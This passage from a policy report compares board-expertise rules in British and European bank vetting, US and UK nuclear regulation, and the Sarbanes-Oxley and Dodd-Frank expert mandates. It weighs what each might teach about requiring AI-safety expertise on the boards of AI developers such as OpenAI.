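The UK government now wants to reduce the number of approvals. Its reforms began with consultations in July 2025, and the aim is to halve the regime's burden, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The regulators made the first changes in April 2026. One of these lets an unapproved stand-in stay in the post for longer when a bank unexpectedly loses a senior manager. A stand-in can serve for 12 weeks, and the bank used to need approval for a permanent successor within that time. Now it only has to submit the application by then, as A&O Shearman's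 *UK regulators final policy on reforms to the SMCR* (2026) explains.

The second round needs an act of Parliament. According to HSF Kramer, the government will use the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which it introduced in the Lords in May 2026. A&O Shearman's *HMT response to consultation feedback on reforming the SMCR* (2026) describes a new power for the regulators to choose cases in which a bank could notify them of a senior appointment instead of asking permission. The Treasury also plans a shorter legal deadline for the remaining approvals, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT response to financial services growth and competitiveness strategy cross cutting reforms* (2026). Britain is therefore cutting back on prior approval in the industry that has used it longest, while some people want to extend it to AI companies. The EU is moving towards more prior approval, at least for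 large banks.

### Paul Flowers and the Co-operative Bank

The best-known failure of British vetting came under the older, broader system. Paul Flowers was a Methodist minister and Labour councillor who had worked in a bank for about four years as a young man. He became chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010 with the approval of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator. The FSA had already toughened its vetting after the financial crisis and begun to interview candidates for important posts, including Flowers.

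The FSA knew that Flowers was not a banker. Clive Adamson, who was involved in the decision, later told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the regulator had relied on two deputy chairs with financial experience to make up for this. In June 2013 the bank revealed that it had a capital shortfall of £1.5 billion, and Flowers stepped down. When the committee questioned him that November, he put the bank's total assets at about £3 billion, but the correct figure was £47 billion.

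Two inquiries reported in 2014, one by the Treasury Committee and one by Christopher Kelly, a former senior civil servant commissioned by the bank and its parent group. Both were scathing about the bank's governance. Kelly found that the board had too little banking experience and failed to oversee the executives properly. The committee also criticised the FSA for letting Flowers take the job.

A better-qualified chair might not have saved the bank. Kelly traced much of the shortfall to a large book of bad commercial property loans that the bank took on when it merged with the Britannia Building Society in August 2009, before Flowers was chair. The executives who ran the bank afterwards were experienced in finance, but in 2016 the PRA fined two of them, Barry Tootell and Keith Alderson, and barred them from senior roles. The FCA banned Flowers from the industry in 2018 for misusing his work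 phone and email account, not for knowing too little about banking.

The ECB's current rules might not have stopped Flowers. He would have missed the threshold for a chair, since he had neither ten years of recent relevant experience nor much theoretical knowledge of banking. But the bank could have argued that his deputies had the experience and knowledge he lacked, which is close to the argument that the FSA accepted. A fixed minimum with no exceptions would have kept him out, but it would also exclude the software executive, whose skills a bank with failing computer systems might need.

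### Does vetting make banks safer?

No research appears to settle whether director approval works. Supervisors publish case counts and processing times, which measure activity rather than effectiveness. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports a widely held opinion that the British regime has made firms safer and sounder. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. However, firms have some reason to give their own regulator favourable answers, and the survey did not compare them with firms outside the regime.

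Academic research also offers little evidence on whether vetting directors works. In a 2004 paper, the economists James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine compared bank regulation in 107 countries and found little sign that stronger official supervision went with better or more stable banks. But their measure of the rules for opening a bank counted eight items that an applicant might have to submit, and only one was information about future directors, so the study cannot isolate the effect of vetting. Countries may also adopt stricter rules because their banks are in trouble, which would make the rules look less effective than they are.

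There also seems to be no good causal evidence on whether vetting changes who sits on boards. Researchers would need to know whom banks would have chosen without vetting, and banks do not publish the names of people they decided not to put forward. The 30 withdrawals in 2025 suggest that the ECB changes at least a few appointments each year, but they do not show whether the replacements were any better.

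Vetting can also exclude people wrongly. In Ireland, an appeals tribunal raised concerns about how fairly the central bank assessed candidates. An outside review led to a dedicated vetting unit from January 2025 and a committee under a deputy governor to oversee important decisions, according to Arthur Cox's *Central Bank's gatekeeping expectations across firms and individuals*. The reforms do not seem to have made the process slow. The central bank took 50 days on average to approve someone in 2025, according to ByrneWallace Shields' *Central Bank Implements Fitness and Probity Recommendations*. That was less than half the ECB's average, though the Irish figure also covers many smaller firms.

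Buch and Donnery acknowledge that it is difficult to measure what supervision achieves, because a bank's health depends on so much else. Big banks also rarely fail, so researchers have few cases to study. Researchers could compare banks just above and below the size at which the ECB takes over the approval of directors, around €30 billion in assets. But the ECB takes over nearly all other supervision at the same size, so any difference might have nothing to do with directors.

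The 2024 directive may allow a better test. Some countries already vetted directors before they started, while others are only now required to do so for the top posts at large banks. If early vetting matters, candidate withdrawals should rise and removals of sitting directors should fall in the second group, relative to the first. That result would show only that vetting changes appointments. Finding out whether it made banks safer would take many more years and probably another banking crisis.

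## What qualifications does nuclear regulation require, and of whom?

Nuclear regulators test competence more rigorously than bank supervisors do, but they mostly test the people who run the reactor. In the United States, an operator must pass a written exam and a practical test before working the controls alone, while a director of the company that owns the plant needs no nuclear knowledge. Britain's regulator goes somewhat further by expecting the board of a nuclear company to understand safety, and it can reject members of a committee that advises the company on safety.

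In the US and Britain, one organisation, the licensee, holds the licence to run a nuclear site and is responsible for its safety. The regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the US and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in Britain.

| Who | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operators | Personal licence from the NRC after two tests | Authorisation by the licensee |
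| Plant managers | Minimum education and experience, under an industry standard | "Suitably qualified and experienced", as judged by the licensee |
| The company | Must be "technically qualified" | Must have enough competent people and control changes to its organisation |
| Its directors | Name, address and citizenship | Board as a whole should understand nuclear safety |

### The people at the controls

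The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to decide what qualifications operators need and to license them individually. The detailed rules are in Part 55 of the federal nuclear regulations (eCFR, *Operators' Licenses*). They cover operators, who work the controls, and senior operators, who may also direct other operators.

The written exam draws on 14 topics, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures. The senior operators' exam adds seven more, including how to choose the right procedure when something goes wrong. For the practical test, candidates walk through the plant and then usually run a simulator that copies its control room. They must respond to alarms, keep the reactor under control in an emergency and work as part of a team. Before they apply, trainees must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, on the plant or the simulator.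 The employer may write both tests and grade the written one, but the NRC must approve the tests first.

An operator's licence covers one plant and expires after six years, or when the operator leaves the company. Operators take a practical test every year and a full written exam at least every two years. Anyone who works fewer than five 12-hour or seven eight-hour shifts in a quarter must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before operating the controls again. The ECB's two-year rule for bank directors is much less strict.

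Even strict licensing can test the wrong things. During the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, licensed operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. The presidential commission that investigated found that candidates from the plant had scored above the national average on the NRC's tests, but that their training had not prepared them for the accident. Afterwards, the industry and the NRC put much more weight on simulators and on diagnosing unexpected faults.

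The NRC is now loosening some of these rules. In September it proposed making the licensing of control-room staff more flexible, according to the trade press report *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). Part 53, a separate set of rules for new reactors, came out in March 2026. Its requirements for individual licences apply to plants that depend on operators to limit an accident (eCFR, *Operator licensing*). The NRC therefore seems to concentrate its testing on the people whose mistakes could do the most harm.

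### Managers and the company

A nuclear plant manager does not need a personal licence for the job. Instead, a company applying to run a reactor must describe its organisation and its staff's qualifications, as the NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.8* explains. Companies usually meet this requirement by following an industry standard, ANSI's *Selection, Qualification, and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014), which sets minimum education, experience and training for each type of job. The NRC endorsed that edition in 2019, with some exceptions.

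Like the ECB's thresholds for bank directors, the standard relies heavily on years of experience. Its first edition, from 1971, required a plant manager to have ten years of responsible experience in power plants, at least three of them in nuclear plants, although study could replace up to four of the other seven. Under the 1981 edition, as the NRC interprets it, a radiation protection manager needs four years of experience in the field, three of them at a professional level. The NRC's guidance describes one acceptable method, so a company can argue for another.

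NRC staff also examine an applicant's corporate management and the engineers who support the plant from headquarters. They follow *Management and Technical Support Organization*, a chapter of the NRC's review plan. They assess whether the organisation can do the job, but do not certify individual executives.

Before granting an operating licence, the NRC considers whether the applicant is "technically and financially qualified", a test set out in the agency's *Common standards*. The applicant is normally a corporation, which can meet the technical part of the test by employing enough people who know how to run a reactor, even if none of its directors do.

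### Do any American rules reach the directors?

US nuclear regulation appears to contain no competence requirement for individual directors of a licensee or its parent company. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of applications; general information* (2011) requires a corporate applicant to give the names, addresses and citizenship of its directors and principal officers, and the new Part 53 repeats this in eCFR's *Contents of applications; general information*.

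The question about citizenship concerns foreign control. As the NRC explains, the Atomic Energy Act prohibits licences for companies that foreigners own, control or dominate, though Congress relaxed the ban in 2024 for investors from some friendly countries. Where a plant has a large foreign investor, the NRC has sometimes accepted a plan that reserves certain board positions or safety decisions for US citizens. So the agency does influence who sits on a nuclear company's board, but it has done this to protect national security rather than to get more nuclear engineers onto boards.

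The licensee is often a subsidiary, so the NRC's tests apply even less directly to the parent company's directors. The NRC considers the parent when it examines foreign control or a change of ownership, but it does not require the parent's directors to show that they understand reactors.

The NRC could probably change this without a new law. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications*, it may ask for information about an applicant's technical qualifications, character and "any other qualifications" the agency considers appropriate. That wording arguably covers a rule requiring every licensee to have a director with nuclear experience.

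### The British committee

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence, and breaking one is a crime. Condition 12 requires licensees to make sure that only suitably qualified and experienced people do work that could affect safety. The licensee itself appoints the people who control or supervise the most safety-critical operations. ONR does not set them an exam, though it can require the licensee to remove someone ONR considers unfit.

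Condition 36, on organisational capability, applies to the company as a whole. The licensee must have enough money and people to operate safely, and before changing its structure or staffing in a way that might affect safety, it must assess the change. ONR can order it to halt such a change. Companies show that they comply by keeping a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts and skills they need to stay safe. A company that planned to cut its safety engineers by a third would have to show that the remaining staff could still do the work. An AI regulator with a similar power could have asked OpenAI about the departures from its Superalignment team in 2024, although the condition works better for planned cuts than for resignations in protest.

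British regulation also covers boards, but less strictly. In guidance rather than licence conditions, ONR expects a licensee's board to be in real control of the site, lead on safety and understand enough to question what managers tell it. These expectations apply to the board as a whole, much like collective suitability in banking. No director needs ONR's approval, whereas a bank's chair needs the ECB's. The expectations also apply mainly to the licensee rather than to its parent company. For example, the French company EDF controls the subsidiary that runs Britain's working nuclear power stations, and ONR expects the subsidiary's board to understand the stations.

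The firmest British rule on expertise near the top of a company is Condition 13, which requires each licensee to have a nuclear safety committee. The committee has at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operations, and it cannot meet without an independent member present. The licensee refers certain safety matters to the committee for advice, including those that ONR specifies.

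The licensee must send ONR each new committee member's name, qualifications, current posts and relevant experience as soon as it makes the appointment. If ONR disagrees with the appointment, the person must leave the committee. Together, the members must have the qualifications and experience to give authoritative advice on any matter likely to come before them.

The committee can only advise, but the licensee must tell ONR, with reasons, if it intends to reject any of the advice. The licensee must also send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days.

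### Expert bodies outside the company

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a US government body that oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. Congress created it in 1988 and required its members to be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety" with relevant competence, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes when she proposes it as a model for her AGI board. It has up to five members, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the President choose members.

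The board can investigate and make recommendations, but it is weaker than the board Hastings-Woodhouse wants because the Secretary of Energy may reject its recommendations after giving reasons. The statute sets no test for who counts as a respected expert, so in practice the President and the Senate decide.

The board's history suggests two problems with such a rule. First, the seats are hard to keep filled. For much of the time since 2019, the board has had only two or three members. Second, expertise does not guarantee support for strong oversight. In 2017 the board's chair, Sean Sullivan, a former submarine officer, privately urged the White House to abolish the board, according to the Center for Public Integrity. He may have been right that it had outlived its usefulness, but Congress presumably did not expect a member chosen under the expertise requirement to seek the board's abolition.

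The five commissioners who head the NRC need no particular qualification, Hastings-Woodhouse notes, even though they regulate every commercial reactor in the country. They get independent technical advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body established by the Atomic Energy Act. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to speed up licensing by focusing the committee's reviews on novel designs and other important safety issues. This may be a sensible use of scarce experts when most applications resemble earlier ones. A similar rule would save much less time in AI, because nearly every frontier model is novel in some important way.

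### Davis-Besse

In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident, although its operators had passed the NRC's tests. Cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and workers found that the boric acid in it had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water inside.

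There had been warning signs for years. Boric acid had built up on the lid, and staff did not fully clean it off during the refuelling shutdown in 2000. Airborne rust clogged radiation monitor filters so quickly that workers had to change them every few days. In 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, argued for waiting until its next refuelling shutdown, and the NRC agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed in large part because it wanted to limit the company's costs.

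The main investigations do not seem to have blamed a lack of formal qualifications among the managers. FirstEnergy's own analysis found that management had focused on production and done the minimum to satisfy the regulator, and that bonuses for senior managers rewarded production more than safety. The plant's safety review board, made up of experienced nuclear staff and outsiders, also missed the problem.

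FirstEnergy replaced most of the plant's senior managers, and the reactor stayed shut for two years. As a condition of restarting, the NRC required annual outside assessments of the plant's safety culture as well as its engineering for five years. It also fined the company $5.45 million. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that employees had misled the NRC. Juries later convicted an engineer and a former manager of concealing information from the agency.

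The NRC tightened inspections of vessel lids across the industry and in 2006 added safety culture to its routine oversight of plants. It did not add a qualification rule for directors. FirstEnergy still strengthened its board, appointing William Cottle in 2003. He had run the company operating a large nuclear plant in Texas.

Davis-Besse is good evidence that qualified people can miss or ignore an obvious danger when their employer rewards production. It does little to show that qualifications are useless, since nobody knows how many accidents licensed operators have prevented. The case gives some support to requiring expertise on boards, but it also shows the limits of doing so. The company's priorities were set at the top, where nobody was required to know about reactors, and a director like Cottle might have asked why the filters kept clogging. But he could have asked only if someone had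 told the board about the filters, and the people who knew had been slow to recognise or report how serious the problem was.

### What would carry over to AI

Nuclear regulation certifies individual operators, sets experience standards for managers and assesses the company as a whole, so anyone who wants a test for AI directors cannot simply borrow one from it.

Even the operators' exam would be difficult to copy for AI. The NRC can examine people on 14 topics because engineers largely agree on how a reactor works and what an operator should do when a pump fails. Employers can teach those topics through standard courses, and a simulator can reproduce the plant because it already exists. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on how to show that an advanced model is safe, and no simulator can reproduce a model that nobody has trained yet. A nuclear licence can last six years because the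 reactor hardly changes in that time. AI developers replace their main models several times a year, so an exam written now might test methods that no longer work when people need them.

The nuclear precedent is also a weak argument for not testing the directors of AI companies. At a nuclear plant, the operators make the decisions that can cause a meltdown within minutes, and the utility's directors do not. At a frontier AI developer, some of the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to release a model, come up only a few times a year and leave time for the board to consider them. If regulators should test the people whose mistakes could do the most harm, as the NRC seems to do, the case for testing an AI company's directors is stronger than the case for testing a utility's.

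Britain's nuclear safety committee would be much easier to copy than the exam because Condition 13 does not depend on a syllabus. A regulator could require each AI developer to appoint such a committee, submit its members' qualifications and report any advice the developer rejected. The regulator would still need staff who could judge those qualifications, as ONR's own nuclear specialists can. OpenAI's SSC can already halt a release, a power the British committees lack. But no regulator can reject the SSC's members for lack of expertise, and the California memorandum does not require OpenAI to report when it rejects their advice.

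## What happened when the law required financial and risk experts on boards?

Congress has twice tried to get experts onto board committees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, led most large listed companies to name a financial expert on their audit committees. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the banking crisis, required large banks to put someone with risk-management experience on a risk committee. Regulators loosened both definitions of an expert after companies complained that too few people would qualify. Companies with financial experts on their audit committees tend to have cleaner accounts, but nobody seems to have shown that either requirement caused an improvement.

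### Disclose or explain

Section 407 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires a company to disclose each year whether its audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the outside auditor, includes at least one financial expert. If it does, the company must name the expert and say whether they are independent of management. If it doesn't, the company must explain why. Under this "disclose or explain" rule, a company can comply without having an expert, and shareholders decide whether its explanation is good enough.

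Congress left the details to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, which set them out in *Disclosure Required by Sections 406 and 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (SEC, 2003). The company's board decides who counts as an expert, and no regulator approves the choice. The board can't decline to decide, or list everyone's qualifications and leave readers to judge. The SEC also took the words "at least one member" in the act to rule out a "collective" expert, meaning several members who only together have the required expertise. On this point the American rule is stricter than collective suitability in European banking.

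Large companies complied quickly. The share of S&P 500 boards that identified a financial expert rose from 21% in 2003 to 91% a year later, according to figures from the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart in Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005). The number of named experts rose from 146 to 832.

Some of that rise came from relabelling existing committee members as experts. The rule took effect only for financial years ending on or after 15 July 2003, so many companies had not yet had to report when Spencer Stuart first counted. The stock exchanges had also required a member with a financial background since 1999, and many of the 832 were probably already on their committees. But nearly half of the experts who joined audit committees in 2004 were new to the board, so companies also recruited from outside their boards. The option to explain why they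 had no expert made little practical difference for large companies.

### How the SEC loosened the definition

The SEC's first draft defined a financial expert as someone who had prepared or audited accounts. The final version also included people who had analysed accounts or managed the people who prepared them.

| | First proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting principles and financial statements | Understanding | Understanding |
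| Estimates and reserves, such as expected losses on loans | Experience applying the principles to items comparable to the company's own | Ability to assess how the principles apply in general |
| Financial statements | Experience preparing or auditing comparable ones | Experience preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating ones of comparable complexity, or actively supervising people who do |
| Internal controls over financial reporting | Experience | Understanding |
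| The audit committee's job | Understanding | Understanding |
| How the person learned all this | As an accountant, auditor, finance chief or controller of a company that reports to the SEC, or in a job the board judged equivalent | In those jobs at any company, by supervising people in them, by overseeing or assessing companies or auditors, or through "other relevant experience" |

The definition of a financial expert drew more comments than anything else in the SEC's proposals, and most commenters thought it was too narrow. Small companies expected trouble finding anyone who qualified. Some companies said they already had exemplary audit committees, but that no member would meet the definition. Others argued that committee members oversee the accounts rather than prepare them, and can hire an accountant when they need one. In industries with unusual accounting, such as insurance, the few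 people with the right experience might all have ties to a competitor.

The SEC conceded most of this, though an expert still had to have all five attributes. The wider definition let in investment bankers, venture capitalists and financial analysts, who read other companies' accounts sceptically. It also let in regulators, and executives who had supervised a finance chief. The SEC tried to limit this last group by requiring "active" supervision, meaning that the executive had helped to resolve accounting questions, and a chief executive did not qualify automatically. But the company's own board applied the test, so a board that wanted to count a friendly former chief executive as an expert could probably do so.

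Some candidates feared that the title of financial expert would make them a target for lawsuits. The SEC therefore added a safe harbour, under which naming someone as the expert doesn't give them greater duties or liability than the rest of the committee, or reduce anyone else's. The safe harbour covers only the title, and in Delaware what a director knows can still count against them. A court there held a director liable in *In re Emerging Communications* (2004) for approving a buyout, partly because he was an investment manager who knew the industry and had good reason to think the price was unfair. An AI safety researcher on a Delaware board who approved a release they had reason to think was dangerous might face a similar argument.

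### Do financial experts improve the accounts?

DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, tested whether investors cared about the difference between the SEC's two definitions. They studied 702 outside directors appointed to audit committees before Sarbanes-Oxley came into force, and measured how far each company's share price moved, beyond what the wider market would explain, over the three days around the announcement. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert. They did not react when the member's financial expertise lay elsewhere, the group that the SEC's final definition added. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, put the gain for accounting experts at 1.3%.

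The gain came mostly at companies that were already well governed. DeFond and colleagues suggest that good governance helps a company make use of an expert. If so, adding an expert to a weak board may achieve little, though those are presumably the boards lawmakers most want to change.

Other studies of share prices found gains. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* (Davidson, Xie and Xu, 2004) looked at 136 announcements, mostly by small Nasdaq companies, and found that prices rose when the new member had financial expertise. CFO also reported a study by Douglas Coates, M. Laurentius Marais and a colleague, in which companies that added accounting experts between 2000 and 2004 had share prices 4.6% higher on average than companies that did not. That figure is harder to trust than a three-day reaction, because companies that were doing well may have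 found it easier to recruit experts. Share prices also measure only what investors expect an expert to do.

*Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2013) reviews three studies of companies whose accounts had gone wrong. One covered 44 companies that committed fraud, another 87 that the SEC had taken action against, and the third 159 that had to correct their published results. In all three, these problems were less common where audit committees had more financial expertise. A separate study linked expertise to fewer weaknesses in internal controls. The three studies of misreporting all used data from before Sarbanes-Oxley, when companies had more freedom to choose their committee members.

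Badolato and colleagues then asked whether experts still help if managers don't respect them. They measured the status of directors and managers by how many other boards they sat on and whether they had been to an elite university. Between 2001 and 2008 the average number of financial experts on audit committees rose every year, while the committees' status relative to management fell. Companies had recruited people such as retired auditors, who knew accounting but whom large companies would not previously have considered as directors.

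In a given year, about 2.8% of companies had an accounting irregularity, which the study identified from lawsuits and from enforcement actions over intentional misconduct. The risk was 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points lower where the audit committee had high status relative to management. Expertise reduced the risk only on high-status committees. Badolato and colleagues found the same pattern in abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments larger than a company's business seems to justify. They are often a sign that managers are making profits look better than they are. The combination of status and expertise made no difference to honest mistakes, which suggests that such committees deter cheating rather than catch more errors.

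Among the types of expert, only those with supervisory experience, such as former chief executives, were associated with fewer irregularities, and again only on high-status committees. This counts against concluding from DeFond and colleagues that the SEC should have kept its narrow definition. Both findings could be right if investors reward technical knowledge while managers are more wary of people they see as their equals. The measure of status is crude, though, and a director with many other board seats has less time for each.

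Experts may also be less likely to catch a determined fraud than the public imagines. One audit committee chair told researchers cited by Badolato and colleagues that detecting fraud was "totally beyond the competency of any audit committee member".

### Did the law make a difference?

All of these studies compare companies that chose their own directors. A dishonest chief executive has far more reason than an honest one to keep accountants off the audit committee. Companies with experts on the committee would then tend to have clean accounts even if the experts did nothing to improve them, and forcing a dishonest company to appoint one might not help.

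The effect of Section 407 is very hard to test directly because it applied to nearly all public companies at about the same time, which left researchers no natural comparison group. It also took effect alongside many other changes, such as a requirement that chief executives personally certify the accounts. Researchers do not appear to have separated its effect from that of the rest of the act.

A related rule from 1999 is easier to study. That year the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require audit committees of at least three directors, all independent. In *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes*, Kim and Klein (2017) studied 1,122 companies, comparing those that already met this standard with those that had to change. Share prices in the two groups did not react differently as the rule took shape, and the accounts of the companies that had to change did not improve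 afterwards relative to the others. Investors did not expect a benefit even at the companies with the worst accounts, the ones the regulators had in mind.

This rule was about independence and size rather than expertise, so it doesn't show that section 407 failed, but it shows how misleading comparisons between companies can be. Several earlier studies had found less fraud at companies with fully independent audit committees, yet forcing other companies to adopt them had no visible effect. About 2% of companies, including Apple and Costco, used an exception to keep a member who was not independent, citing the member's experience and expertise. Kim and Klein suggest that regulators could replace the requirement with a duty to disclose, as in section 407, and let each company publicly choose between independence and expertise.

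### The risk expert at large banks

The Dodd-Frank Act goes further than section 407 because a large bank cannot comply by explaining why it has no expert. It must have a risk committee with at least one member who has experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own most large American banks, had to interpret this requirement.

The Fed's first proposal would have required an expert with experience of developing risk-management practices, measuring risks and testing controls, all at banks or similar financial companies. Banks replied that no single director was likely to have done all of this and that there would be a shortage of candidates (Federal Register, 2014). Some asked the Fed to copy the SEC's definition.

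The final rule asked only for experience in "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures", and the standard depended on the size of the bank:

- At listed banks with assets of $10 billion to $50 billion, the experience could come from outside finance. A senior executive from a large company in a risky industry might qualify, so a former airline boss could perhaps have filled the seat.
- At banks with $50 billion or more, it had to come from a large, complex financial firm, such as a bank, a securities broker or an insurer.

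*The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (Wishnick, 2026) reports that the rules now cover only banks with at least $50 billion in assets, so the airline boss would no longer qualify. A bank should be able to show that its expert's experience is relevant to its risks. But Dodd-Frank gave the Fed no power over how banks select their directors, so the Fed, unlike the ECB, does not approve the expert in advance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the committee's chair must be independent of management. The text does not appear to require the same of the expert, who could apparently be one of the bank's executives.

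The wording is still loose. In 2023 another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), proposed requiring banks with $10 billion or more in assets to have a committee member with experience "commensurate" with the bank's size and complexity. Bank Director's *What's a Risk Expert?* noted that this did not settle who counts as a risk expert, and reported that few large banks had directors with specific risk-management skills. The FDIC dropped the proposal in 2025.

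An article published by GARP, which certifies risk managers, argues for a much tighter rule. It would require risk committee members to have managed risk at a bank, and each committee to include at least one specialist in each main type of risk, such as credit or interest-rate risk. GARP's members would benefit from such a rule, but the article makes a good point about types of risk. Someone who spent twenty years judging business loans satisfies the Fed's wording but may know little about how rising interest rates affect a bank's bonds.

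### Did risk committees make banks safer?

Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), tried to measure the effect of the law itself. They studied two of its requirements together, a risk committee and, at banks with $50 billion or more in assets, a chief risk officer. They describe their method in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Using data from 2005 to 2018, they compared banks that had to create a committee or appoint a risk officer with banks that already had one when the act passed. They also compared banks a little above the $10 billion threshold, which had to create a committee, with banks a little below it, which did not.

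Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured risk in five ways, including swings in the share price, the estimated chance of default and the share of bad loans. Risk fell significantly in 3% of 120 versions of the test, about what chance alone would produce. It rose significantly in 14% and showed no clear change in the rest. The 14% suggests that the law may have increased risk, but many of the tests overlap, and the researchers conclude that the requirements had no significant effect in either direction.

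This is much better evidence about a mandate than anything on section 407, but it doesn't separate the effect of the expert's seat from that of the whole committee. Committees with real experts might therefore have done better than those with nominal ones. The years after the deadline were also calm for American banks, and a risk committee may matter most in a crisis.

Among banks that chose to set up a risk committee before 2010, those with more risk expertise on the committee had fewer bad loans and earned better returns for the risk they took. Banks that waited for the law to require one showed no such benefit. This fits the idea that experts help boards that want them, but it is only a correlation. Some banks with more expert boards also took greater risks before 2008.

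The next crisis came in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse collapsed. Both had risk committees under the Fed's rules. Wishnick recounts that Silicon Valley Bank's committee tolerated breaches of the bank's internal risk limits and approved transactions that left it more exposed to rising interest rates. Credit Suisse's American committee had been overseeing risk when the bank earlier lost $5.5 billion from lending to a single family's investment office. These cases show that a bank can comply with the rule and still take ruinous risks, but two failures can't show that the committees were useless, since nobody counts the disasters that other committees prevented.

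Wishnick thinks the Fed looked for the wrong kind of person. Risk management developed as a profession that helps companies take profitable risks for shareholders, while Dodd-Frank was meant to protect the public from bank failures. A director who spent a career in that profession may know exactly how much risk the bank is taking and consider it a good bet. Wishnick accepts that such experience helps a director challenge managers, but does not think it is enough.

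### Writing a definition for AI

The SEC and the Fed each had to choose between a strict definition of an expert that few people met and a loose one that companies could satisfy easily, and both moved towards the loose one. AI companies could also complain of a shortage of experts, with more justification, because accountants and bankers far outnumber AI safety researchers.

Suppose a state adopted Fan and Nguyen's committee and defined an expert as someone who has done research on making advanced AI safe. Of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined its board in September 2026, would clearly qualify. If the state followed the SEC and also accepted people who had supervised technical work on AI or had "other relevant experience", OpenAI could fill the committee without appointing anyone new, because Bret Taylor could cite his AI start-up, Adam D'Angelo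 Quora's chatbot service and Paul Nakasone his years in cybersecurity.

A strict definition has its own drawback if Badolato and colleagues are right about status. A university safety researcher with no other board seats might struggle to restrain a world-famous chief executive. The finding about accounting fraud may not carry over to decisions about AI models, but a company that wanted a board that wouldn't challenge its chief executive could satisfy a strict rule by picking a junior researcher.

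Disclose-or-explain would be the easiest model to copy. It needs no regulator to vet candidates, and the S&P 500 figures suggest that big companies dislike admitting that they have no expert. The SEC's 2022 proposal on cybersecurity would have required companies to name any director with expertise in it, but not to explain why they had none. But disclose-or-explain relies on investors to object to a bad explanation. Investors lose money when accounts are false, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people, so investors have less reason to object. Section 407 also works through annual reports to the SEC, which most private companies do not file. If Anthropic completes its listing, it will have to disclose whether its audit committee has a financial expert. A matching rule on AI safety would then apply to Anthropic too, but probably not to OpenAI until it also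 sold shares to the public.

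## What happened when regulators sought cybersecurity, privacy and safety experts for boards?

American authorities have had little success using rules to get technical experts onto boards. In 2023 the SEC dropped a plan to make listed companies name any directors who were cybersecurity experts. Facebook, California's electric utilities and Boeing faced stronger requirements after scandals or disasters. New directors joined their boards, often with qualifications only loosely related to the problem, and serious failures or allegations followed in all three cases. The EU instead requires companies in important sectors to train all their directors in cybersecurity.

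### The rule the SEC dropped

In March 2022 the SEC proposed that a listed company should name any director with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise fully. The information would have appeared in the annual report and in the documents that shareholders receive before they elect directors. The SEC did not define expertise, because cybersecurity covers so many different jobs, but it listed three things for companies to consider:

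- previous work in the field, for example as an information security officer, a security auditor or a manager of responses to attacks
- a degree or certification in cybersecurity
- other relevant knowledge or skills, in areas such as security engineering, security policy or risk management.

The third item was so broad that a director who had never secured a network could arguably have counted as an expert. The proposal also copied the liability safe harbour that covers financial experts on audit committees.

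The SEC received more than 150 submissions on its wider package of cybersecurity rules, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *SEC Finalizes New Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules*. The SEC cited 11 letters in support of the part on directors' expertise. Some came from investors, who said they needed the information to vote on directors. Others came from organisations that train or certify people in cybersecurity, such as the SANS Institute and ISC2. ISC2, whose business would have benefited, wanted certification to be a prerequisite for counting as an expert.

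The SEC cited 35 letters arguing that cybersecurity is not fundamentally different from the other risks directors oversee without specialist training. The American Bar Association wrote that companies face a changing range of risks, so directors need broad skills more than knowledge of one subject. Microsoft and the New York Stock Exchange also objected.

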